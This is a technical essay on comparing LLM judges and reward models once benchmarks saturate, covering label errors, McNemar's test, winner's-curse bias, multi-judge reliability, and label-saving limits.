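The level of the top scores can suggest why a set no longer separates judges. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. The highly saturated math benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, whereas most writing benchmarks saturated at top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this difference to taste, since a math problem determines its answer, while the best story depends partly on preferences that the prompt doesn't specify. So if judges of math answers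 level off at 80%, taste is unlikely to be the reason, and faulty labels or a weakness that the judges share are worth checking for.

Faulty tests can make a saturated benchmark look as if scores could still rise. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. Many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, so the highest achievable score was lower than it seemed.

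A judge with a near-perfect score can also have a consistent weakness. When Vendrow and colleagues asked models which of two events happened second, several gave the first event more than 85% of the time. Such a weakness barely lowers the score on a broad test if only a few questions involve it. A judge that misses every bug of one rare kind might get only two of 164 code pairs wrong, so it helps to group the remaining errors by type as well as count them.

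Scores on RewardBench's code pairs come close to showing mastery, though of a narrow skill. Its math pairs are closer to a saturated benchmark with known validity problems, which Akhtar and colleagues call the worst case in their slides because the high scores create false confidence that a question is settled.

Whether a test set separates judges well enough also depends on what the judges are for. A judge that is wrong on 1.8% of pairs has about a one in twenty chance of getting all 164 right, while one that is wrong on 0.1% will usually get them all right. Someone comparing two chatbots may not care about this difference in error rates, but over a million verdicts in a training run, the first judge would make about 18,000 mistakes and the second about 1,000.

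## What a ceiling does to a ranking of judges

Findeis and colleagues' tool-using judge beats an ordinary judge by 34 points on one set of code pairs and loses by up to 9 points on another. Ordinary judges made almost no errors on the second set, so adding tools could lower the score much more than raise it. Near a ceiling, the order of the best judges also depends on only a handful of pairs, so a few wrong labels or a little luck can reverse it.

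### The same tools on four sets

A language model first decides whether a tool would help check each answer. The judge then checks each answer separately with the tools that fit: a web search for factual claims, a code interpreter for programs, and the same interpreter with special instructions for arithmetic. A language model then reads the question, both answers and the results of these checks, and picks the better answer. If no tool fits, an ordinary judge decides.

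The table compares GPT-4o using the ArenaHard prompt with the tool-using judge that falls back on it. The loss on RewardBench's code pairs is the largest among the four ordinary judges.

| Set | Pairs | ArenaHard alone (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench code | 984 | above 97 | up to 9 points lower |
| RewardMATH | 483 | 87.91 | 92.55 |
| GSM8k hard | 116 | higher than any version with tools | around 56 |
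| APPS | 310 | 38 | 72 |

Someone who tested only on RewardBench would conclude that running code makes a judge worse at judging code, while the APPS pairs suggest the opposite. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code interpreter adds some noise. The same amount of noise can do visible harm on one set and hardly matter on the other. Let *a* be the ordinary judge's agreement, and suppose the tools spoil a share *u* of its right verdicts and repair a share *v* of its wrong ones. The new agreement is

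*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*v*

If the tools change 10% of the right verdicts to wrong and 61% of the wrong ones to right, agreement on APPS rises from 38% to 72%. At the same rates, a judge that starts at 97% falls to 89%. The tools would raise agreement for any judge that starts below about 86% and lower it for any judge that starts above that.

These rates are only an illustration that fits the APPS result. The real rates must vary between sets, since the tools also helped a judge that started at 87.91% on RewardMATH. But the imbalance doesn't depend on the exact rates. On RewardBench's code pairs, a perfect tool could raise the judge's score by at most 3 points, or about 30 pairs across the six languages, while a loss of 9 points is about 89 pairs. A set on which a judge already scores near 100% can therefore give clear evidence that a tool does harm, but hardly any evidence that it helps.

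The sets also differ in ways that have nothing to do with a ceiling:

- **The starting point.** On APPS, ordinary judges preferred the wrong programs, so some of the gain came from overriding that preference.
- **The kind of bug.** RewardBench's two programs often differ by a single symbol, which is easy to spot when they are side by side. The tools check each program separately, and a few tests can miss the bug in the wrong one.
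- **The kind of mistake.** Many of the GSM8k hard pairs turn on how to read the question, which running code can't settle.
- **The number of runs.** On RewardMATH, the ordinary judge's score is an average of five runs, but the tool-using judge had only one.

The ceiling explains why the tools could show little benefit on the RewardBench code pairs, but not why they hurt performance there. Testing the same tools on easy and hard pairs built in the same way would help separate the ceiling's effect from other causes.

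Judges' ranks often change a lot from one test set to another. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges, found that ranks shifted by up to 14 places between MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Some of these shifts must reflect real differences in skill, but when many judges are nearly tied on a set, luck alone can move a judge several places.

### Only the disagreements count

To find out which of two judges is better, we need only the discordant pairs, which one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. Pairs that both judges get right or both get wrong "carry no information about a difference between them" (*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, 2026).

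McNemar's test uses only these pairs. If the two judges are equally good, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss, and the test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. Two methods both succeed on 7 and both fail on 4. The new method fixes 8 of the old one's failures and breaks 1 of its successes. Nine tosses of a fair coin give a split of 8 to 1 or worse, in either direction, with probability

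*p* = 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.039

By the usual convention, a result is significant if *p* is below 0.05, so this one just qualifies.

Suppose judge A gets all 164 pairs right in one language of RewardBench's code section, and judge B gets five wrong. The judges differ on only those five pairs, and A is right on all of them, so *p* = 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. A's perfect score therefore doesn't show at the 5% level that A is better. GPT-4o already made at most five errors in each language, so no later judge could significantly beat it on any one of them.

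This result depends on using the exact two-sided test. A one-sided test of whether A is better gives 0.031. The textbook formula for comparing two percentages gives about 0.02, but it relies on an approximation that is inaccurate with so few errors.

The two-sided test needs at least six discordant pairs to give a significant result. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), which compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini, skips the test when there are fewer than five discordant pairs. In one comparison it did test, the two models were 14.3 points apart, but *p* was 0.39. These figures are consistent with 28 questions, 12 of them discordant and split 8 to 4.

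A larger set makes six disagreements more likely. Suppose judge A is perfect and judge B is right 97% of the time. A test needs about 260 pairs to have an 80% chance that B makes at least six errors. If B is right 99% of the time, the test needs about 790. RewardBench has 984 code pairs, more than either number, but they are not independent. A judge that misunderstands a single problem can produce six disagreements, one in each language.

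When both judges make errors, the lead needed for a significant result depends on how often they disagree.

| Discordant pairs | Least uneven significant split | Lead on a 500-pair set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 9–1 | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 15–5 | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 33–17 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 61–39 | 4.4 points |

A 2-point lead on 500 pairs is significant if the judges disagree on 20 pairs, but not if they disagree on 50. This is why *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, prefers McNemar's paired test to one that treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Two judges usually find the same items hard, and the paired test accounts for this.

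Leaderboards rarely list the discordant pairs, but the total errors are sometimes enough to tell whether a lead is significant. On RewardBench's math pairs, ArmoRM made 6 errors and Skywork-Reward made 10. If they had no errors in common, the discordant pairs would split 10 to 6 and *p* would be 0.45. If Skywork-Reward also made all of ArmoRM's errors, the split would be 4 to 0 and *p* would be 0.125. ArmoRM's lead can't be significant in either case, or with any overlap in between.

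The same method supports the result on RewardMATH, where the ordinary judge made about 58 errors and the tool-using judge made 36. Even if the two judges had no errors in common, which is the least favourable case, *p* would be about 0.03. The tool-using judge's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which problems were in the set.

Some disagreements are only noise in the judges. Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same recordings, with some randomness in its output, and found that 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average of 13.6% for single runs at a higher level of randomness. At 6%, two runs of one judge on 500 pairs would produce 30 discordant pairs, and one run would typically lead the other by five or six pairs, or about 1 point. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce the effect of which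 problems happen to be in the set.

Removing easy pairs can make a judge's lead look larger without adding any evidence for it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs built from 2,092 questions. Most judges scored above 90% on most of the skills measured, so the paper also reports results on 245 items that at least one judge got wrong. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5%. If the subset includes every item that any judge missed, both models got every discarded item right. Adding those items back would shrink the 9-point gap to about 1 point, but it wouldn't change the result of McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong.

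Selecting items by the judges' own errors is also circular, as Li and colleagues recognise. They made a second hard subset of 139 items by having Gemini 2.5 Pro revise both answers, without using the judges' results. This avoids the circularity, though Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the seven judges.

### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels matter most when the best judges make few errors. On GSM8k hard, with two wrong labels in 116 pairs, a perfect judge would score 98.3%. Suppose a second judge makes one mistake on a correctly labelled pair and also prefers the wrong answer in both mislabelled pairs. It would be right on only 113 pairs but agree with 115 labels, so it would score 99.1% and rank above the perfect judge.

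A judge that repeats every mistake in the answer key will outrank a perfect judge if the key contains more mistakes than the first judge makes on the other pairs. This hardly affects the results on GSM8k hard, where judges scored around 56%. But on a set where the leading judges miss only three or four pairs, two wrong labels can easily change which one ranks first.

Random label errors are less harmful. Suppose each label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, whatever the pair. A judge whose true accuracy is *a* gets credit when it is right and the label is sound, or when both are wrong, so its expected score is

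*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the gap between any two judges shrinks, on average, to 1 − 2*e* times its true size. With 5% wrong labels, a true lead of 2 points becomes 1.8 on average, and the expected order stays the same.

Wrong labels make one judge's lead over another harder to detect. Reversing a label reverses both judges' results, so a pair that only one judge got right counts for the other judge instead. The number of such pairs stays the same, but the average lead shrinks. If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, a test needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs to detect the lead equally well, which is 23% more with 5% wrong labels and 56% more with 10%.

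*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, checked how random errors affect a ranking of models. It reversed labels at random in 1,000 simulations, using error rates based on observed disagreements and higher rates. The new rankings had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic errors.

Even a few systematic label errors can reverse the order of two judges. For example, judge A might make 5 mistakes on 500 pairs, while judge B makes the same 5 plus 10 more. If ten labels are wrong at random, A still leads by between 9 and 10 pairs on average. But if eight of the wrong labels are on the ten pairs that only A solves, and the other two are on pairs that both solve, A appears to make 15 mistakes and B only 9, so B ranks first.

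Eight out of ten is an extreme case, but wrong labels tend to be concentrated on hard items. The person or model that wrote the answer key is more likely to make a mistake on a hard problem, and a weaker judge may make the same mistake. Good evidence of this clustering comes from image recognition, where people have carefully relabelled the large ImageNet test set. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used 66 image classifiers to look for hard images in that set. About 11% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on images that every classifier got wrong. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

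Correcting the labels tends to raise strong models' scores most. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found this in the task of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence. It scored the same answers from each model against successively better labels, so only the labels could have changed the scores. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared nine models before and after experts corrected its test labels, and their ranking changed.

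Errors in the answer key can also favour the stronger model, if it has learned them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that, on mislabelled images, larger image classifiers matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. In one experiment, the smaller of two models scored higher on corrected labels once the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points.

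Neither pattern always changes a ranking. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the existing test sets, the models stayed in the same order. Guo found that correcting the labels for about half of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model got wrong, moved the top ten models by at most two places. Rankings of judges on a nearly saturated set probably change more easily, because the judges are often only two or three pairs apart.

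One reward model appears to have benefited from label errors in this way. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the verdicts of 114 models and treated a label as suspect if stronger models were less likely to agree with it. Most reward models agreed with suspect labels 38% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, agreed with 78% of them. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs, drawn partly from public preference data. Land and Bikel can't tell whether this data included test items or the developers tuned the model too closely to these benchmarks.

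Land and Bikel's method flags about 9% of RM-Bench's items, averaged over its four domains. By a rough calculation, agreeing with 78% of those labels instead of 38% would add about 3 points to the overall score, which is as large as the model's lead over Qwen3.5-27B in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The 78% and 38% figures come from several test sets combined, so the true effect on RM-Bench could be smaller.

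The share of suspect labels varies widely between test sets. Land and Bikel's method flags only 4 of the 1,346 code and math pairs they used from RewardBench, so wrong labels lower the ceiling only slightly there. In RewardBench 2's math section, it flags 13 of 149 items, or 9%, even though people had checked every one by hand. At that rate, most of the 19 or so math questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed could involve doubtful labels. But some of the flagged labels are probably right. The method can't distinguish a label error from a wrong answer so tempting that strong models converge on it while weak ones guess.

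### Averaging full and open subsets

An overall score usually combines subsets of very different difficulty, and saturated subsets shrink the gap between judges without helping to show which is better. Suppose two judges both score 98% on code, but one scores 80% on math and the other 88%. With equal weights, their averages are 89% and 93%, so the 8-point difference in math becomes a 4-point difference overall. If the benchmark has three saturated subsets and one with room to improve, the overall difference falls to 2 points.

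The choice of which subsets to average can also change which judge ranks first, even if every individual score is accurate. An equal-weight average of RewardBench's code pairs and RewardMATH, using the largest reported loss on code, would put the tool-using judge about 2 points behind ArenaHard. Replacing RewardBench's code pairs with the APPS pairs would put it 19 points ahead.

An average can also cancel out real differences. Sun and colleagues tested how well AI judges could tell whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 914 of the 1,019 recordings and GPT-5.5 on 912. Claude led by 198 to 191 on the 284 hard recordings, so GPT-5.5 led by five on the rest. Neither lead is visible in the overall score, though both are too small to mean much.

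On the same test, Gemini 3.5 Flash judged seven more recordings correctly than GPT-5.4 overall, but ten fewer of the hard ones. This reversal comes from the mix of successes and failures, and doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better at hard cases. Gemini accepts too many failures, which lowers its score more on the hard recordings because the agent succeeded in only 30% of them, compared with 43% overall. When successes and failures count equally, Gemini leads on the hard recordings too, by 65.7% to 63.0%.

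Li and colleagues found that judges that were good at spotting invented facts tended to be bad at spotting missing qualifications, with a rank correlation of −0.86 across the seven judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on the 245 hard items, but it caught only 59.2% of the missing qualifications, 11 percentage points less than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Someone who needs a judge to catch missing qualifications would do better with Haiku, despite its lower overall score.

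### Why the winner's score is too high

The judge at the top of a ranking is usually there partly by luck, because its score is the highest of many noisy scores. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If ten equally good judges are each right 97% of the time and make their errors independently, each makes 4.9 errors on average on 164 pairs, but the best of the ten averages only 1.9. That is a score of 98.8%, so the top judge appears to make over 60% fewer errors than a typical rival.

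Real judges tend to make the same errors, which reduces the inflation in the winner's score. If their errors were as correlated as those of the nine models Kohli studied, the score would be about 1.4 points too high instead of 1.8.

Near the ceiling, the bias in the winner's score is smaller in points, because scores vary less there, but it hides a larger share of the winner's errors. If ten independent judges were each right 70% of the time, the winner's score would be about 5.5 points too high, which would hide 18% of its errors. At 97%, the score would be 1.8 points too high, which would hide about 60% of them.

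Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this bias on 14 public leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems attempt 500 software repair tasks. They drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems on each sample. They measured how far the leader's score in each sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks, averaged this excess over the samples, and scaled it down because a larger set has less noise.

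By this method, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. One leader came first in only 30.5% of the samples and the other in 29.0%, while the third-place system came first in 26.4%. The data couldn't determine the order of the thirteen systems in the leading group. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

Across the 14 leaderboards, the estimated bias in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest bias was on a set of 50 tasks, where 19 of the 81 models shared the lead. A score near the ceiling doesn't always mean a tie at the top. On another set, the leader scored 98.25% with no other model in the leading group, and the estimated bias was 0.18 points.

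To test their correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each set in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. It can overcorrect when the real differences between systems are about as large as the noise, which is common among leading judges. It also doesn't account for models that have seen the test items.

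Halving the bias takes about four times as many items, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Keeping the items private doesn't help, because the bias comes from picking the highest score. The same bias arises when a developer tries ten prompts for one judge and reports the best result. Even if the prompts are equally good, the reported score will still be too high, and the judge may rank above another whose developer tried only one prompt.

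## Comparing judges once a set is saturated

When the best judges are only a few pairs apart, evaluators can look for differences that the score leaves out, add more judges or items, predict results on harder problems, or test the judges on real work. The main studies of the first three approaches ranked models that answer questions, so applying their methods to judges takes an extra step. Researchers have tested reward models on real work. Benchmark scores were a good predictor of how well a reward model picked the best of several answers, but only a rough guide to how useful it was for training.

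### Knockout rounds on the same answers

Two programs can pass the same tests even if one handles unusual inputs better. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use such differences to rank models with nearly equal scores. They collected answers from eight models on each of four benchmarks: HumanEval, GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and BFCL-v2, which tests whether models call software functions correctly.

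For each task, GPT-5.5 sorts the eight answers into rough tiers, which are used to seed a knockout tournament so that the likely best answers don't meet early. In each match, it compares two answers on a fixed list of principles, and for each principle it votes for one answer or a tie. For math, the principles are correctness, sound reasoning, completeness and clarity. Votes are weighted by GPT-5.5's stated confidence, and the answer with the higher total wins.

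After a close match, GPT-5.5 writes a more specific check for later rounds. On one HumanEval problem, the only item on the first checklist was whether a program handled details that the tests don't cover. Later checks covered whether it examined all three inputs and rejected 3.0, which is a whole number but not stored as an integer.

Having GPT-5.5 compare every pair of answers is more thorough, but it takes 28 calls per task. SEAL takes about 12, and on HumanEval it cost $59, compared with $174 for the full comparison. The table gives the rank correlation between the full ranking and each of three cheaper ones.

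| Benchmark | Original scores of the eight models (%) | Original ranking | Scoring each answer alone | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3–100 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 96.0–97.8 | −0.57 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 71.0–94.5 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| BFCL-v2 | 65.3–86.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

SEAL also picked the same winner as the full comparison on all four benchmarks. But the models were close to tied only on HumanEval and GSM8K, where the tournament added little. On HumanEval, scoring each answer alone matched the full ranking as well as the tournament did and cost $17. On GSM8K, the ranks that Chen and colleagues list give a correlation of 0.81 for both methods, not 0.83 for SEAL. The tournament did clearly better only on MMLU and BFCL-v2, where the original scores already separated the models.

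The bigger objection is that GPT-5.5 also produced the full ranking, using the same principles. A high correlation shows that the tournament is a good substitute for the full comparison, but it doesn't show that either ranking is right. If GPT-5.5 rates a certain style of explanation more highly, that bias affects both rankings.

On GSM8K, the full ranking nearly reverses the original one. DeepSeek-R1 moved from last place to second, and Qwen3-235B from third to last. The original scores differ by at most 1.8 points, or about three problems in 150, so their order is mostly luck and the new order could be an improvement. But when nearly every answer is correct, the votes depend mainly on how well the model explains its solution. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a model that ranks higher for its explanations also solves more hard problems.

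The same idea could work for judges that explain their verdicts. On RewardBench's code pairs, a referee could check whether the judge identified the bug or picked the right program for a bad reason. This method couldn't rank reward models, which output only a number. The referee would need to be a strong model unrelated to the judges it ranks, or its preference for its own model family could determine the ranking.

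### Why more items can't correct a single judge

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) explains why adding tasks wouldn't average out GPT-5.5's preferences. In the study, nine judges scored answers from up to 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on items from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and on a new set of items chosen to separate systems. The judges scored each answer three times, from 0 to 5.

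Anand splits the variation in scores into real differences between systems, with variance σ²ₛ, and several kinds of error. For *n*ᵢ items, *n*ⱼ judges and *n*ᵣ repeated runs, the error variance is

σ²ₛᵢ/*n*ᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

- **σ²ₛᵢ** measures how much the systems differ in which items they do well on.
- **σ²ₛⱼ** measures how much the judges differ in which systems they favour overall.
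- **σ²ₛᵢⱼ** covers preferences that a judge shows only on particular items.
- **σ²ₑ** is the noise between repeated runs.

A judge that is equally strict with every system adds no error, because its strictness cancels out when we compare them.

Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + error variance)

With one judge, adding items shrinks every error term except σ²ₛⱼ, which isn't divided by *n*ᵢ. So however many items we add, reliability can't exceed

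σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

A judge that likes one system's style will like it just as much on the thousandth item as on the first.

With all nine judges, this limit was 0.60 for a single judge on MT-Bench, well below the conventional target of 0.8. Excluding an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate left six current judges and raised the limit to 0.798. For these six, the limit was between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three sets. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers instead of a general 0-to-5 scale also raised the limit, from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same items and judges.

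The limit also depends on how different the systems are. If the variance of their real differences were a tenth as large and the judges' preferences for particular systems stayed the same, the limit would fall from 0.60 to 0.13. A single judge is therefore least reliable when the systems are nearly tied.

Using several judges shrinks the σ²ₛⱼ term only if their preferences differ. Anand recommends adding judges before items and estimates that MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items. It needs so many because having only 30 items already causes nearly all the error that a reliability of 0.8 allows. By a rough calculation from Anand's variance figures, about four judges would be enough with 100 items. Adding judges first therefore makes sense only if the set already has enough items.

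Asking judges to compare answers instead of scoring them helped more than adding judges. When four judges compared each system's answer with one from a fixed model, the limit for a single judge rose to 0.986. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the bottom of its margin of error, 0.934, is above every limit measured with 0-to-5 scores. Pairwise judging added a different error, though, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators therefore need to run both orders.

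Even a very reliable panel can be wrong, because judges with the same preference can produce the same wrong ranking every time. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, Anand went from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The panel recovered between 23% and 32% of the experts' top three systems, depending on the number of judges and items, compared with 19% by chance.

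The limit doesn't apply when we test judges against an answer key, because no other judge is scoring them. More pairs then improve the ranking, unless their labels repeat the same systematic errors.

### Predicting hard results from easy ones

A model's correct solution to an easy problem may still help predict how it would handle a hard one. Researchers at LASR Labs (an AI safety fellowship) and six other institutions tested this in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the next group's abilities.

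A problem counted as saturated if the three strongest older models all solved it. The prediction methods used only correct solutions to these problems, including the models' visible reasoning. The researchers then measured the newer models' actual abilities on the remaining, harder problems. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty on a common scale.

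The best method showed a judge two correct solutions and asked which came from the more capable model. If a new model wins *w* of *n* comparisons with an older one, the method converts the result into

ℓ = ln[(*w* + 1)/(*n* − *w* + 1)]

Comparisons between older models, whose abilities are known, show how much ℓ rises for each unit of ability. Call this slope *k*. If the older model has ability θ, the estimate for the new one is

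θ + ℓ/*k*

For example, if a new model wins 60 of 80 comparisons against an older model, ℓ is 1.07. If *k* is 1.5 and the older model's ability is 0.5, the new model's estimated ability is about 1.2. The method averages such estimates over many older models and gives more weight to benchmarks on which the judge's preferences track ability closely.

The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions for 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the older ones.

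| Method | Math | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Length and wording | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Rating one solution at a time | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had the lowest error on every task, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Those tasks produce long records of a model trying things out and using tools, which give a judge more to compare.

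The baseline is also easy to beat, because new models are usually better than old ones. By a rough calculation from the paper's overall ability estimates, this general progress accounts for about nine tenths of the baseline's error for coding in early 2026, and differences among the new models account for only about a tenth. Predicting that a whole generation will improve is easier than ranking its members, but ranking is the task that needs help when a set is saturated.

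In math, the method failed when models changed abruptly. In early 2025, its error was 3.97, compared with 3.41 for the baseline, because it badly underestimated the first models that reason at length. Its error was also slightly higher than the baseline's in early 2026 (0.57 against 0.41), and comparing more solutions increased the error further. The researchers suspect that the judge's systematic mistakes add up instead of averaging out.

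In one such mistake from the paper, a judge compared two correct answers to a physics question and preferred the one with the longer derivation, whichever came first. The judge missed a false statement in that derivation.

The method also did less well when the easy problems were completely saturated. On only the problems that every older and newer model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. In math it reached 0.81 times, only a small advantage over the baseline.

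An evaluator could use this method on judges by comparing their explanations for correct verdicts instead of models' solutions. The evaluator would have to calibrate it with older judges whose results on harder pairs are known and clearly different. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested only models that solve problems. Given the paper's results in math, an evaluator would need to check predictions for judges on math pairs against labelled hard pairs before relying on them.

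### Picking the best of several answers

A more direct approach is to test judges on the job they are meant to do. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and the programming set HumanEval+. A small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all the answers. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

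That correlation covers reward models ranging from poor to excellent, and would be weaker among the leaders. If a group's benchmark scores were a fifth as spread out, and the quality of its picks varied just as much around the trend, the correlation would be about 0.33. The benchmark is therefore much better at separating good reward models from bad ones than at showing which of two leaders would pick better answers.

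Best-of-16 tests can saturate too. If the model writing the answers is right 99% of the time, picking at random scores 99% and a perfect judge scores only 100%. Using a weak model like Tulu leaves more room for judges' scores to differ, but a judge good at catching a weak model's mistakes may miss the subtler ones of a strong model. The fairest test uses the model whose answers the judge will have to choose among, on problems that this model sometimes gets wrong.

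### Training a model

*RewardBench 2* also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kim and colleagues used. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained on similar preference data with DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce weaker results. But those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 and suited the model being trained all brought it to about the level of the DPO version.

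The model family mattered more. Training worked much less well when the reward model and the model being trained had different starting points, and some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did poorly for this reason. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were poor at training Tulu 3 8B SFT, even though both models descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different mix of prompts from the one used in PPO.

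For training, *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends that developers apply the data and methods behind a high-scoring reward model to a model from the family they want to train, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

All 17 reward models use the same tokenizer as Tulu, because mixing tokenizers is hard to implement, so we can't tell from the experiment how reward models from more distant families would do. It also covers only one small model and one algorithm. The main drawback of testing judges by their use is that the result is directly relevant to a developer with the same set-up but can't provide a general ranking. Every reward model also needs its own training run.

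### How many labels an older judge can save

Evaluators can also write new, harder pairs, but someone has to label them. To reduce that work, an existing judge can label thousands of pairs while people label a few hundred to measure and correct the judge's bias. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much human labeling this can save.

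Suppose we want to know how often a new judge is right. It agrees with an older judge's labels on 85% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs that people have labelled, the new judge scores 86% by the older judge's labels and 91% by the true ones. The older judge's labels made the score 5 points too low there, so we add 5 points to the 85% and estimate 90%. This estimate is unbiased, but measuring the correction on only 500 pairs adds noise.

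The best version of this method gives the cheap labels less weight when they are less informative. How much it helps depends on ρ, the correlation across pairs between the new judge's score by the true labels and its score by the older judge's labels. Even with unlimited cheap labels, it multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the only scores are right and wrong, no other unbiased method does better unless it also uses the content of the individual items. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the older judge is no more accurate than the new one. In that case, using the older judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

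For example, if the new judge and the older judge are each wrong on 10 of 100 pairs, each disagreement between them is a warning that the new judge may be wrong. In the best case, the older judge is right on all 10 pairs that the new judge gets wrong, which gives 10 correct warnings. But the older judge's own 10 errors then fall on pairs that the new judge gets right, which gives 10 false alarms. Half of the 20 warnings are therefore false, and identifying them requires true labels.

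In this best case ρ² is 0.44, so the older judge saves 44% of the labels. As both judges improve, the saving approaches but never reaches 50%. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, and when both are wrong on a pair, they agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. If they share half their errors in the example, the saving falls to about 20%.

In practice, these methods have reduced the number of labels needed only modestly. Dorner and colleagues calculated that the best possible gain on MMLU and MT-Bench was below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm answers helped a little. Earlier studies of such methods rarely found gains above 50%, which is equivalent to needing a third fewer labels.

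Scoring new judges by an older judge's labels, with no human labels, can exactly reverse their true order. Suppose each new judge is right on every pair that the older judge gets right, and on some others too. The older judge's labels are wrong on those other pairs, so a new judge is marked wrong for each one it gets right, and the most accurate judge gets the lowest score.

The limit is looser when labelling a pair is easier than judging it. If the labelling model makes half as many errors as the judge under test, an evaluator may need as few as a quarter of the human labels. Unit tests and answer keys can make labelling easier, so the limit matters most for code without tests and for explanations whose reasoning has to be right. If measuring a new judge's accuracy on such pairs takes 1,000 human labels, labelling with an older judge that is no better can reduce that to 500 at best.

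Ranking two judges can take far fewer labels than measuring each one's accuracy, because only the pairs they disagree on affect the ranking. If they disagree on 200 of 5,000 new pairs, people need to label only those 200 to find out which judge is more accurate on the whole set.
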